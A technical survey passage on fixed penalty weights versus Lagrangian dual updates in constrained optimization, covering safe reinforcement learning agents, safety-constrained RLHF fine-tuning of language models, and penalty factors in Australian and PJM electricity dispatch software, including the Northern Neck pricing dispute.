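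CSPO stayed within the limit on all nine tasks. Its costs on the four navigation tasks were between 23.4 and 24.4, just under the limit. When it did break the limit during training, it took an average of 2 to 8 epochs (of 20,000 simulated steps each) to recover, depending on the task, compared with 5 to 26 for PPO-Lagrangian. Most of this improvement seems to come from the immediate penalty itself, since an augmented Lagrangian method without the slope adjustment recovered in 3 to 5 epochs and was faster than CSPO on three of the nine tasks.

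CSPO did not always achieve the highest reward. On HalfCheetah its reward was 2,008, while at least four other methods achieved more within the limit, one of them reaching 2,871.

Rankings like these depend heavily on how well each team set up the competing methods. On PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian scored 9.4 in the experiments of Milosevic and colleagues and 21.8 in those of Belouadah and colleagues, at almost the same cost. On HalfCheetah, it scored 3,033 and 1,841 respectively. These differences are larger than many of the differences between methods, so the case for fixed penalties over dual updates is weaker than any one of these papers suggests. However, the slow correction and oscillation of plain dual updates appear in all of them.

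### Sweeps over fixed weights

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, measured the effect of making the weight larger than necessary. Their agents earn reward for visiting as many different situations as possible, as evenly as possible, subject to a safety limit. The penalty is the squared violation times a fixed weight. In a gridworld, they varied the weight by a factor of 20,000 and recorded roughly how long training took to converge.

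| Weight | Epochs until convergence |
|---|---|
| 0.005 | 2,200 |
| 0.01 | 2,800 |
| 0.1 | 3,500 |
| 1 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 7,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 |

Violations shrank as the weight rose. Once the weight was large enough to enforce the limit, raising it further hardly changed how well the agent explored, but training took longer. The same was true in a harder task, in which a cart has to swing up a pole without leaving a short stretch of track. At weights from 10 to 200, the average exploration score stayed between 787 and 826, with no clear trend.

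The slowdown was much milder than their theory allows. In their convergence theorem, the number of updates grows in proportion to the weight, and the data needed per update grows with the square of the weight. The sweep used a squared penalty, which generally has no finite threshold, so it does not directly test the threshold for a hinge. Zhang and colleagues report that P3O, which uses a hinge, trained stably over a wide range of weights.

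Wolf and colleagues also compared their fixed penalty with a dual-update method whose settings they had tuned. Over the last 1,000 epochs in the gridworld, the fixed-penalty agent was within 0.01 of complying at 92 percent of checkpoints, compared with 51 percent for the dual-update agent. On the cart task, the figures were 94 and 53 percent. The guarantee for the dual-update method covers only the average over all of training, so violations at some checkpoints can cancel against unused room at others. A designer who deploys the latest policy when training stops may therefore deploy one that violates the constraint.

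### Why large weights hurt

A learning agent takes steps of finite size, and a large hinge weight makes some of them very large. Suppose the agent in the worked example changes x at each step by 0.01 times the slope of its penalized reward. Just inside the limit the slope is 4, so x rises by 0.04 per step. Just outside, the slope is 4 − w. With w = 6, x falls by 0.02 and stays close to 4. With w = 100, one step over the limit moves x back to about 3, and x takes about 20 steps to return before the cycle repeats. The agent with the larger weight therefore spends most of its time well inside the limit, although the optimum is the same for both weights.

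Noise in the measured cost has a similar effect. The agent estimates its average cost from a limited number of episodes, so when it is near the limit it will sometimes appear to violate it when it does not. As with the random disturbances in the section on tolerances, a large weight then makes the agent settle inside the limit. This may be why so many agents trained with a hinge ended there. If their weights of 20 or 30 were far above the thresholds, even a small chance of an apparent violation would have pushed them away from the limit.

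The weight also multiplies errors in the direction of each step. An agent that exceeds the limit has to estimate which changes to its policy would reduce the cost. If the estimated slope of the cost is off by 0.1, the error in the penalized slope is 0.6 at a weight of 6 and 10 at a weight of 100. An error of 10 is more than twice the marginal reward at the limit, so the agent may make large changes to its policy that have little to do with reward or safety. Averaging over more episodes reduces the error, but reducing it tenfold takes a hundred times as much data.

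Another source of error is that P3O predicts the cost of a new policy from data collected under the old one. Zhang and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the penalized objective is at most proportional to

(1 + κm)·√δ,

where m is the number of limits and δ measures how far the policy has moved. To keep this bound constant at a large κ, an agent that doubles the weight has to cut δ to about a quarter, so it learns more slowly. A designer therefore has reason to choose a weight above the threshold, but not far above it.

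Since nobody knows the threshold in advance, some methods raise the weight during training. One version of P3O multiplies it by a constant factor at each step until it reaches a maximum, and EPO also increases it gradually. The agent can then learn the basic task while the penalty is still mild, but it commits more violations early on. Those violations are acceptable in a simulator, where a collision does no damage, whereas an agent learning in the real world would cause harm while the weight was still too low.

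## Experiments with language models

The harm in a chatbot's answers cannot be counted directly, the way a simulator counts collisions, so developers train two extra models to score the answers, a reward model for helpfulness and a cost model for harm. Fine-tuning, which adjusts a language model after it has learned to write, then maximizes the helpfulness score subject to a limit on the harm score.

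### Safe RLHF

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced this set-up in *Safe RLHF*. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the standard way to fine-tune a model on people's judgments of its answers. Annotators ranked pairs of answers once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and labelled each answer safe or unsafe. The cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. It gives higher scores to more harmful answers, with zero as the boundary between safe and unsafe.

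Dai and colleagues first wrote the limit as a cost of at most zero for every answer to every prompt. They then replaced it with a limit on the average cost, because standard reinforcement learning works with averages. Their Lagrangian is

average reward − λ·(average cost − limit),

and a dual update changes λ after each step:

new λ = λ·exp(α·λ·(average cost − limit)),

where α sets the speed. Because the update multiplies λ, the multiplier can shrink toward zero but never reach it, and it changes fastest when it is already large. Dai and colleagues also divide each fine-tuning step by 1 + λ, so a large multiplier changes the direction of the step without making it enormous. This avoids one of the problems that large weights cause for simulated agents.

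They fine-tuned Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. The limit on the average cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two, which added a safety margin. Annotators judged 53.08 percent of the original model's answers harmful, compared with 2.45 percent after the third round. The stricter limit does not explain the whole drop, because the team also added new attack prompts before the second and third rounds.

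Dai and colleagues compared the dual update with fixed linear penalties at seven weights: 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. The two lowest weights sacrificed harmlessness and the three highest sacrificed helpfulness. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the dual update. In theory, some fixed weight should match the dual update, because the average reward and average cost are both linear in the probabilities of the answers, which makes the problem convex over all possible policies. The objective also includes a penalty on drifting away from the original model, which makes the optimum at each weight unique. However, the weights tested were widely spaced and could easily have missed the right one, and a trained model may not reach the optimum at any weight.

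*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (2024) describes Safe RLHF as more complex and unstable than standard RLHF because it adjusts the language model and the multiplier at the same time. A fixed hinge penalty removes the need to adjust the multiplier.

### A fixed hinge penalty

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, maximize

average reward − w·max(0, average cost − limit)

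with a constant weight w. They also replace the cost model with one that estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that an answer is unsafe.

Their Theorem 4.1 assumes that every reward lies between −R and R. It states that if w is at least R/ε, the penalized optimum exceeds the limit by at most ε and earns at least as much reward as the constrained optimum.

To check this, let a be the penalized optimum, with violation v, and let b be the constrained optimum, which incurs no penalty. Since a scores at least as well as b,

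f(a) − wv ≥ f(b).

It follows that f(a) ≥ f(b), which is the claim about reward, and that

v ≤ (f(a) − f(b))/w.

The theorem allows rewards between −R and R, so the difference f(a) − f(b) can be as large as 2R and the weight must be at least 2R/ε. A weight of R/ε would be enough if rewards lay between 0 and R. The published proof misses the factor of two because it treats the reward of the constrained optimum as nonnegative. A reward model learns from comparisons, so its scores have no natural zero and can easily be negative.

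For example, suppose R = 1 and ε = 0.1, so the theorem requires a weight of 10. If complying has a reward of −1 and a violation of 0.15 has a reward of 1, the violation scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5 at this weight, which is still higher than the −1 for complying. At a weight of 20, the violation scores 1 − 3 = −2, which is lower.

Even with the correction, the theorem guarantees only that the violation stays within a tolerance ε. This is weaker than exactness, because the required weight grows without bound as ε approaches zero. In the worked example, where rewards lie between 0 and 36 for x up to 12, the theorem requires a weight of 72 to keep the violation within 0.5, although a weight of 4 is enough to reduce it to zero.

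Convexity allows a stronger guarantee. Suppose a model that refuses every request has an average cost that is below the limit by s. Refusing everything loses at most 2R of reward, so by the bound in the section on theorems, the multiplier is at most 2R/s. Any larger weight enforces the limit exactly, at least for the best of all possible policies. With R = 10 and s = 0.4, any weight above 50 is enough, while the corrected theorem requires a weight of 2,000 to keep the violation within 0.01.

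Pandit and colleagues chose their weight by trying several values rather than by using R, and settled on 20 for the main experiments. If R were 10, the corrected theorem would allow a violation of 1 at that weight, which is no guarantee because the cost cannot exceed 1.

### Tests of the weight

The effect of the weight was clearest on jailbreak prompts, which disguise a harmful request so that the model will answer it. When Pandit and colleagues let the weight vary between 3 and 10 during training, many answers to jailbreak prompts remained unsafe. With the weight fixed at 30, their cost model scored every answer to both ordinary and jailbreak prompts as safe, but many answers received low scores for helpfulness. In the main experiments, which used a weight of 20, the cost model scored 106 of 120 answers to jailbreak prompts as safe.

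In the first of these runs, unlike the others, the weight changed during training, so the runs differed in more than the size of the weight. Still, simulated agents show the same pattern.

In theory, excess weight on a hinge penalty should not make the model too cautious. In practice it did, and one likely reason is noise in the measured cost, as with simulated agents. The training program averages the cost of a small batch of answers and applies the penalty if that average is over the limit. Pandit and colleagues used batches of four prompts per processor.

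A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose that each answer is either harmful, with a cost of 1, or harmless, with a cost of 0, and that the limit on the average is 0.5. Let p be the probability that an answer is harmful, and suppose that average reward rises by 5 per unit of p. If the penalty applied to the true average, any weight above 5 would give p = 0.5. In batches of four, however, the penalty applies whenever three or four answers are harmful. The expected excess is then

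p³ − p⁴/2,

and its slope is 3p² − 2p³. At the optimum, w times this slope equals 5.

| Weight | Harmful answers, penalty on the true average | Harmful answers, penalty on batches of four |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 50% | 74% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 50% | 33% |
| 30 | 50% | 26% |
| 100 | 50% | 14% |

With batches of four, the model exceeds the limit at a weight of 6, because many batches fall below 0.5 by chance and are not penalized. At a weight of 30, it reaches only about half the limit. Larger batches would bring the last column closer to 50 percent.

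The batch penalty also affects harmless answers. When a batch is over the limit, lowering any answer's harm score reduces the penalty, even if that answer was already safe. Within such a batch, the hinge therefore acts like a linear penalty. Pandit and colleagues report that at a weight of 30, the penalty heavily affected safe answers close to the boundary.

### The weight and the cost model

Pandit and colleagues changed both the penalty and the cost model, so they ran a further experiment to separate the effects of the two changes. They trained four models, one for each combination of cost model (old or new) and penalty method (dual update or hinge). Human evaluators judged the models' answers to prompts from the team's own collection and from JailbreakBench, a standard set of 200 jailbreak prompts.

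| Cost model | Penalty | Safe, own prompts | Safe and helpful, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Dual update | 64.0% | 59.2% | 57.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Fixed hinge | 70.3% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| New | Dual update | 75.3% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| New | Fixed hinge | 93.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

On the team's own prompts, switching to the hinge alone raised the share of safe answers by 6.3 percentage points, and switching the cost model alone raised it by 11.3. Making both changes raised it by 29.6 points, so the hinge added 18.3 points with the new cost model but only 6.3 with the old one. The penalty weight multiplies the cost model's scores, so a better penalty helps little if those scores are poor. The pattern was the same on JailbreakBench, and WildGuard, a safety classifier from another team, ranked the four models in the same order as the human evaluators did.

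One of the two cost models gives a probability and the other an unbounded score, so the same weight imposes a different penalty under each. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the difference in results a better choice of weight would have removed.

Pandit and colleagues tested the old cost model on 1,000 examples from the Safe RLHF data. It flagged 422 of 466 safe answers as unsafe, and its overall accuracy was 58 percent. Dai and colleagues had reported accuracies between 85 and 96 percent for their cost models, and the reason for the gap is unclear. If Pandit and colleagues applied the wrong cutoff to the old scores, for example, they may have overstated the new model's advantage.

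### Safe answers that offset unsafe ones

Both methods limit the average cost, so costs below the limit on some prompts can offset violations on others, as in the examples in the section on tolerances. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) calls this safety compensation. In the paper's example, a model gives two answers, with costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, which is within a limit of zero, but the second answer is unsafe.

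Their method, RePO, applies the hinge to each answer before averaging:

average reward − λ·average of max(0, cost).

A very safe answer now contributes zero instead of −10, so it cannot offset an unsafe one. RePO sorts each batch into safe and unsafe answers, then trains on the reward alone for the safe ones and on the reward minus λ times the cost for the unsafe ones. The weight λ increases by an amount proportional to the average violation until it reaches a cap, and it never decreases.

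Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, the stepwise alignment method, which trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other. They scored the answers with the cost model from Safe RLHF and counted any answer with a cost of zero or less as safe.

| Starting model | Method | Average cost | Safe answers | Change in helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 43.99% | – |
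| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | −0.71 |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.72% | −0.19 |
| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.08% | +1.01 |
| Llama3.2-3B | None | 7.51 | 41.59% | – |
| Llama3.2-3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | −1.20 |
| Llama3.2-3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.73% | +2.90 |
| Llama3.2-3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.46% | +0.16 |

The problem is clearest in the Llama model trained with Safe RLHF, whose average cost of −6.92 is well below zero even though almost a quarter of its answers are unsafe. RePO raised the share of safe answers to 91.46 percent without reducing helpfulness. But it also lowered the average cost to −12.43, so part of the gain may come from stronger pressure toward safety in general. A stricter average limit, like the −3 that Dai and colleagues used in later rounds, might have closed some of the gap.

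Another experiment by Peng and colleagues is better evidence for compensation itself. They started from a model whose average cost was below the limit, although nearly half of its answers were unsafe. Further training with a limit on the average cost made the model no safer, because it already met that limit. Training with a hinge penalty on each answer reduced the number of unsafe answers.

When GPT-4 judged the answers instead, it rated 72.03 percent of those from the Alpaca model trained with RePO as safe, compared with 51.16 percent for Safe RLHF. Both figures are much lower than those from the cost model. The prompts were mostly different, which may explain part of the drop, but both methods had also used that cost model in training.

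Pandit and colleagues chose the average limit because, they argue, a limit on each answer would require training against the worst possible answer, which would be brittle. RePO avoids this by averaging the violations instead of counting only the largest.

A limit on every answer does have a theoretical drawback: no finite weight enforces it exactly. The reason is the penalty on drifting from the original model, which is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, prove that with this term and a linear charge, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by

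exp((reward − penalty)/β)

and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. The same formula holds for a hinge on each answer. The exponential is never zero, so an unsafe answer that was possible in the original model remains possible at every finite weight.

Suppose the original model is equally likely to refuse a request and to give a harmful answer, the harmful answer has a reward 2 higher than refusing and a cost of 1, and β = 1. The probability of the harmful answer is then 50 percent at a weight of 2, 4.7 percent at 5, and 0.03 percent at 10. As this probability approaches zero, allowing slightly more harm reduces the drift penalty by an amount that grows without bound per unit of harm. The shadow price is therefore infinite, as it is when maximizing x subject to x² ≤ 0. In practice, a probability of 0.03 percent may be low enough.

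Peng and colleagues note that strong duality may fail because the problem need not satisfy Slater's condition. Their proof that the penalty is equivalent to the constraint allows the weight to grow without bound, but their algorithm caps it, so the proof does not cover the models they trained.

This difficulty does not arise when a program generates a few complete answers and picks one. Pandit and colleagues tested this with ten candidates per prompt, choosing the one with the highest reward after subtracting a hinge penalty on that candidate's own cost. If at least one candidate is within the limit, a large enough finite weight rules out every candidate that exceeds it. An expert judged the chosen answer safe for 76 of 80 prompts, compared with 49 of 80 when the candidates came from Safe RLHF. The four failures must come from errors in the cost model, too low a weight, or prompts with no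 safe candidate.

### Finding the weight before training

The methods so far find the weight by trial and error or adjust it during training. Chittepu and colleagues calculate it in advance. Their method, LARA, leaves the language model unchanged. It generates several answers to each prompt and picks the one with the highest value of

reward − λ·cost.

Chittepu and colleagues found λ by substituting the formula for the best policy into the Lagrangian. This gives a dual function of λ alone, whose slope is the limit minus the average cost under the best policy for that λ. Raising λ never raises the average cost, so a computer can find the right value by repeatedly halving an interval, keeping the upper half if the average cost at the midpoint is above the limit and the lower half if it is below. The researchers estimated the averages from 2,000 prompts with 20 answers each.

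For a Llama model with 3 billion parameters that chose among 20 answers, they repeated the calculation at several limits. The results show how the shadow price changes as the limit tightens.

| Limit on average cost | Multiplier λ | Average cost reached |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.503 |
| −3.50 | 0.066 | −3.641 |
| −3.75 | 0.266 | −3.887 |
| −4.00 | 0.605 | −4.131 |
| −4.25 | 1.662 | −4.376 |
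| −4.50 | 17.373 | −4.519 |
| −5.00 | None | Impossible |

A limit of −3 was not binding, because the model already averaged −3.503 with no penalty. Tightening the limit from −4.00 to −4.25 nearly tripled the multiplier, and tightening it again to −4.50 raised the multiplier tenfold. At −5.00, no choice among the available answers could meet the limit. A weight that works at one limit can therefore be far too small at a slightly stricter one, especially near the strictest limit that can be met. At most of the binding limits, the model's average ended about 0.13 below the limit.

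LARA uses a linear penalty, so excess weight reduces helpfulness. In tests with separate reward and cost models, raising the penalty weight λ from its calculated value of about 0.6 to 2.0 reduced helpfulness and made the answers only slightly safer. Ratings by GPT-4o-mini barely changed, even when λ was zero. Chittepu and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o-mini rates both helpfulness and harmlessness by a single impression of quality, since its two ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the separate models. λ may also have affected the scores more than the answers.

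The estimate of λ provably approaches the correct value as the numbers of prompts and answers grow, but the bound is very loose. It contains the exponential of the ratio of the largest possible score to β. Even if that ratio were only 1, the bound with 20 answers per prompt would exceed the largest possible error in the slope, so the table is better evidence that the method works.

Huang and colleagues use a similar calculation for fine-tuning in *One-Shot Safety Alignment* (2024). They first minimize the dual function, then fine-tune the model with the multiplier fixed, so training requires no dual updates. As with LARA, the multiplier's accuracy depends on how well the sampled prompts represent those that users will send.

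Capping the multiplier in a dual update is another compromise. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a constrained problem that meets Slater's condition is equivalent to one in which the multiplier is restricted to a bounded range that includes an optimal multiplier. If λ can range from 0 to a cap w, the worst-case λ is w for a policy that violates the constraint and 0 for one that satisfies it with room to spare. The amount subtracted is therefore w·max(0, violation), so a designer who caps a dual update is solving a hinge-penalty problem with the cap as its weight. The cap must be strictly above the optimal multiplier to rule out ties with policies that violate the constraint.

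With several limits, capping each multiplier separately penalizes the sum of the violations. Capping the total of the multipliers, which Liu and colleagues give as an example, penalizes only the largest violation, so the cap must exceed the sum of the optimal multipliers for the penalty to act as a hard constraint.

None of these calculations guarantees that the finished model stays within the limit. Chittepu and colleagues write that HC-RLHF, a method some of them published in 2025, replaces the limit on average cost with a high-confidence guarantee. It trains the model against a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, then tests whether the result meets the actual limit. The test can catch a weight that was too small or a training run that went wrong, but it relies on the cost model's scores, so it cannot detect harm that the cost model misses.

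## Observation of power-grid dispatch software

Every five minutes, the operator of a large electricity grid runs a program that sets the output of each power station. The program looks for the cheapest way to meet demand without overloading a line or pushing a station beyond its limits. If each dollar spent counts as a reward of −1, minimizing cost maximizes reward, and an overload increases reward when it lets cheap power replace expensive power. The program penalizes each megawatt of violation, and operators publish the penalty weights.

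Dispatch programs provide a more direct test of the theorems than trained agents do. The one in eastern Australia is a linear program, so a solver can find the best option almost exactly. If the solution breaks a constraint, the cause is the weights or the constraints, not a poor search. However, a dispatch program doesn't learn, discover new options or hide a flow from the meters, so studying one cannot establish whether a weight would still work on an agent that does these things.

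### Australia's penalty rule

The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) runs the wholesale market in eastern and southern Australia. AEMO's *Schedule of Constraint Violation Penalty Factors* (2024) assigns a factor to each type of constraint and calculates the penalty as

factor × market price cap × megawatts of violation.

The market price cap is the highest price the spot market can reach. According to the Australian Energy Market Commission, it rose from A$20,300 to A$23,200 per megawatt-hour on 1 July 2026. The weights are multiples of the cap, so they rose with it.

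AEMO usually sets the penalty factor above 1, so that a megawatt of violation costs more than a megawatt from any generator. With a lower factor, the program would violate the constraint while an expensive generator stood idle.

Suppose a line into a town is at its limit. Power from outside costs A$50 per megawatt-hour, and the only local generator offers power at the cap of A$23,200. Replacing one megawatt of outside power with local power therefore costs an extra A$23,150 per hour. The factor for the thermal limit on a line is 30, so a one-megawatt overload incurs a penalty of 30 × 23,200 = A$696,000, and the program runs the local generator. If the factor were 0.5, the penalty would be only A$11,600, and the program would overload the line.

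A factor just above 1 would be enough in this example, but electricity spreads over every available path, so an extra megawatt from a generator may relieve a line by much less than a megawatt. If the local generator relieved the line by 0.1 megawatts per megawatt produced, each megawatt of relief would cost A$231,500, and the factor would have to be about 10. With a factor of 30, the program uses the generator as long as it provides at least 0.033 megawatts of relief per megawatt produced.

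This is the same calculation that gives the bound for nonconvex problems in the section on theorems. It requires knowing how fast reward can rise, which designers rarely know, but AEMO does because the price cap limits what any generator can charge.

### The ranking of constraints

When no dispatch satisfies every constraint, the factors determine which ones the program breaks. The table gives some of the 2024 factors, with the penalty per megawatt at the current price cap.

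| Constraint | Factor | Penalty per megawatt |
|---|---|---|
| Zero output or flow for equipment that is out of service | 1160 | A$26,912,000 |
| Limits on how fast a station can change its output | 1155 | A$26,796,000 |
| Capacity of interconnectors (lines between regions) | 1150 | A$26,680,000 |
| A station's stated maximum output | 370 | A$8,584,000 |
| Satisfactory network limits | 360 | A$8,352,000 |
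| Balance of supply and demand | 150 | A$3,480,000 |
| Secure network limits, stability | 35 | A$812,000 |
| Secure network limits, thermal | 30 | A$696,000 |
| Reserves for controlling frequency | 4 to 10 | A$92,800 to A$232,000 |

AEMO chose these amounts to rank the constraints, not to estimate damage, and spaced them far enough apart to preserve the ranking. For example, satisfactory network limits, which protect equipment, have a higher factor than meeting demand, so the program cuts off customers before it exceeds such a limit. It exceeds a secure network limit before it cuts off customers, because the factors for secure limits are lower than the one for meeting demand. AEMO ranks thermal secure limits below stability ones because equipment can usually withstand a thermal overload for much longer than five minutes.

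Penalties of this size would make prices meaningless if they reached customers' bills. AEMO's *Policy and process documentation* describes how the operator removes them from the price. When a run violates limits, the operator loosens those limits and runs the program again.

### Penalties that add up

Ranking constraints by weight is not always enough, because satisfying one constraint can violate several others, whose penalties add up. AEMO found a case involving fast-start units, generators that can start at short notice. If such a unit is generating despite a declared maximum output of zero, AEMO applies a constraint that sets the unit's target to its actual output. This constraint conflicted with both the declared maximum and the limit on how fast the unit could change its output.

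Under the old factors, the penalty per megawatt, in multiples of the price cap, was 360 for breaking AEMO's constraint and 440 + 70 = 510 for breaking the other two, so the program broke AEMO's. AEMO has since raised its factor to 1160 and expects this to solve the problem. The new factor is higher than either of the others, now 1155 and 370, but lower than their sum of 1525, so it is enough only if satisfying AEMO's constraint doesn't break both of the others by the full amount.

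In general, the threshold weight for a constraint includes the penalties on the other constraints that the program must violate to satisfy it. AEMO set several penalty factors just above the sum of such penalties.

| Constraint | Factor | Sum of the conflicting factors |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up profile of a fast-start unit | 1130 | 755 + 370 = 1125 |
| AEMO's instruction to a station for system security | 755 | 380 + 370 = 750 |
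| Balance of supply and demand | 150 | 4 × 37 = 148 |

The 37 in the last row is the sum of the factors for five kinds of reserve (10 + 9 + 8 + 6 + 4). AEMO wants the program to give up all five at as many as four stations before it cuts off customers. The margins in the table are between 2 and 5 times the price cap, enough to allow for the cost of generation.

The order holds only for the combinations that AEMO considered. Giving up all five reserves at five stations would add a penalty of 185, more than the 150 for cutting off a megawatt of demand, so the program would cut off customers first. Stations can also provide reserves only within a certain range of output, and each limit of that range has a penalty factor of 70. The program would break two of these limits (140) to avoid cutting off a megawatt of demand, but not three (210).

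Adding a constraint can also change these sums. In 2023 AEMO added constraints for new reserves that respond within one second, and in February 2024 it revised the entry for supply and demand to account for them. In other cases AEMO leaves a possible conflict unresolved. For example, the factors for one type of emergency restriction ignore the combined weight of the reserves, because AEMO wanted to keep the factors small and thought the conflict unlikely. Numerical accuracy is a plausible reason for keeping them small, since the schedule already contains factors as different as 0.000001 and 1160.

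### Constraints that AEMO allows the program to break

A few constraints have low weights on purpose. Before a planned outage, AEMO gradually reduces the flow on the line it will switch off. A hard constraint with a factor of 26 ensures the reduction finishes in time. A soft constraint with a factor between 0.0002 and 1 speeds up the reduction, but only if this is cheap.

AEMO sets the soft weight equal to the shadow price of the outage limit in its latest forecast, within that range, so the weight is an estimate of the threshold. If the forecast shadow price is A$300, the program follows the faster schedule when doing so costs A$200 per megawatt but not when it costs A$5,000. AEMO prefers a slower reduction to a price spike. For interconnectors, the soft weight is 1.1 times the forecast price difference, slightly above the estimated threshold. Both weights stay the same even if later forecasts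 change.

The smallest fixed factor, 0.000001, applies to a constraint that divides output fairly between stations offering the same price. At the current cap, the penalty is about two cents per megawatt, which is enough to settle a tie but too little to affect other choices.

### Revisions to the weights

Operators keep finding conflicts they did not anticipate. McArdle (2025) reproduces an AEMO notice of changes that took effect on 19 September 2025 in *Update to Constraint Violation Penalty (CVP) Factors*. AEMO added a constraint for periods of very low demand, with a factor of 3. That factor falls between two entries in the 2024 ranking: the least important reserves, at 4, and a constraint that manages financial imbalances between regions, at 2.

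The notice also changed the factors for limits on a station's energy output over time, because these limits could conflict with its stated maximum output. In the 2024 schedule, both constraints had a factor of 370, so neither took priority over the other. AEMO issued another edition of the schedule in December 2025, so some of the other factors may have changed too.

Western Australia has a separate grid, whose dispatch program also uses penalty weights to choose which constraints to relax. AEMO publishes the number of relaxed constraints there every quarter. AEMO's *Urgent Changes to the Dispatch Algorithm* lists three corrections to the weights within six weeks:

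- On 30 October 2025, AEMO raised the priority of constraints related to sudden losses of supply or demand, because the program was breaking them when it should have reduced the size of the possible loss.
- On 5 November, it changed other weights because the program was switching off stations that should have kept running at the minimum output for providing reserves. The program should have accepted a shortage of reserves instead.
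- On 4 December, it adjusted some of those weights again to cover rarer cases, and restored four of the weights from October to their earlier values.

In each case, the program broke a constraint that AEMO wanted it to keep. Finding the best option does not prevent such mistakes, because the best option under the chosen weights may not be the one the designer wanted. AEMO could correct the weights because it saw the program's choices and knew which choices would have been right.

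### How PJM's penalty caps the shadow price

PJM Interconnection runs the grid in thirteen eastern and midwestern US states and the District of Columbia. Its penalty weight for an overloaded line in the real-time market is normally $2,000 per megawatt-hour. PJM's *Proposed Amendment to the Transmission Constraint Penalty Factor* (2022) explains that the weight is both the cost of each megawatt of violation and the most the dispatch program will spend to relieve one.

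If relief costs $300 per megawatt, the program uses it, and the shadow price of the line's limit is $300. If the cheapest remaining relief costs $2,500, the program leaves the line overloaded, and the penalty sets the shadow price at $2,000. Similarly, when the weight is 3 in the worked example, the agent goes to x = 4.5, where the marginal reward has fallen to 3.

Unlike AEMO, PJM lets the penalty affect real-time prices. The price at each location is the sum of the costs of energy, losses and congestion. PJM calculates the congestion cost by multiplying the shadow price of each line by the effect that power at that location has on the line's flow. If an extra megawatt of demand in a town adds half a megawatt to the flow on an overloaded line, a shadow price of $2,000 adds $1,000 to the town's price.

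PJM has used the penalty this way since February 2019, after the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told grid operators to publish their penalties and specify when they could set prices. High prices are supposed to encourage customers to use less power and investors to build generators or lines where the grid needs them. The penalty can therefore change the program's choices at once, and it may also lead people to add new options over time.

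PJM's *Transmission Constraint Penalty Factors* gives these default weights:

| Market | Weight per megawatt-hour |
|---|---|
| Day-ahead, when choosing output | $30,000 |
| Day-ahead, when calculating prices | $2,000 |
| Real-time | $2,000 |
| Real-time, for constraints coordinated with a neighboring grid | $1,000, or another agreed value |

PJM may raise the weight for a line if no available generator can provide enough relief at a cost below the default. Its formula divides a generator's extra cost by the relief it provides per megawatt of output. For example, if a generator offers power at $300 where the price is $50, and each megawatt of its output relieves the line by 0.1 megawatts, the threshold weight for using it is 250/0.1 = $2,500. PJM may also lower the weight when cheaper relief is enough, so that an expensive generator with little effect on the line does not set the price.

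### The Northern Neck case

In 2022 the penalty repeatedly set prices on the Northern Neck, a peninsula in Virginia where the program had almost no way to relieve overloaded lines. Three transmission lines serve the peninsula, from Lanexa, Fredericksburg and Harmony Village. On 5 January, the Lanexa line went out of service for an upgrade that PJM expected to last until at least December 2023. The other two lines could not always carry enough power within their limits.

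The program could dispatch only one set of small gas turbines on the peninsula. Customers there had registered 0.1 megawatts of demand they could cut in an emergency, and PJM estimated that relieving the constraint would take more than a thousand times as much. On winter mornings, the constraint was violated even with the turbines at full output, so the penalty set the shadow price at $2,000. During the day, local solar panels reduced the demand on the lines, and the congestion disappeared.

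The limit covered the flow that would result if another part of the network failed, so the violation did not mean that a line was already overloaded. Whatever the penalty weight, PJM's operators could prepare to cut off some customers if the failure happened. They could also disconnect the constrained line, which removed the violation but increased the risk of an uncontrolled blackout.

According to the D.C. Circuit's *Citadel FNGE Ltd. v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023), the penalty set the cost of congestion 334 times in two weeks, or in about 8 percent of five-minute intervals. Because the turbines were already at full output, a higher weight would have raised the price further without reducing the violation.

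On 31 January, PJM asked FERC for permission to loosen the limit in the program to a level that the turbines could meet. The turbines' offers, rather than the penalty, would then set the price. The change would not affect how operators ran the grid. PJM argued that new generators would take years to build and would lose their purpose once the upgraded line returned to service. The high prices therefore gave investors little reason to build.

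FERC agreed on 18 February and suspended the penalty on the Northern Neck for the rest of the outage. Citadel FNGE, an energy trading firm, objected. Traders can buy financial rights that pay out when congestion is expensive.

Citadel also had some evidence that the congestion was easing. Between late March and late April, Dominion, the local utility, upgraded two sections of the Harmony Village line earlier than planned. Congestion decreased afterwards, although milder weather had already reduced demand. On 31 May, FERC refused to restore the penalty because the problem could return in summer or winter.

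Citadel took the case to a federal appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, which ruled for FERC two to one in July 2023. The majority accepted FERC's finding that the penalty raised costs without a matching benefit, and described the result as "all pain and no gain." It held that FERC did not have to calculate how much prices rose, because even a small increase would be unjustified if it served no purpose.

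By then, Citadel was arguing that the penalty had worked because it had led Dominion to speed up its upgrades. PJM replied that the upgrades were routine and already planned. The majority did not decide the point, because Citadel had failed to raise it properly with FERC. The dissenting judge, Justin Walker, thought FERC had ignored the evidence and changed its test from whether the penalty would help relieve the congestion to whether the upgrades would end it completely.

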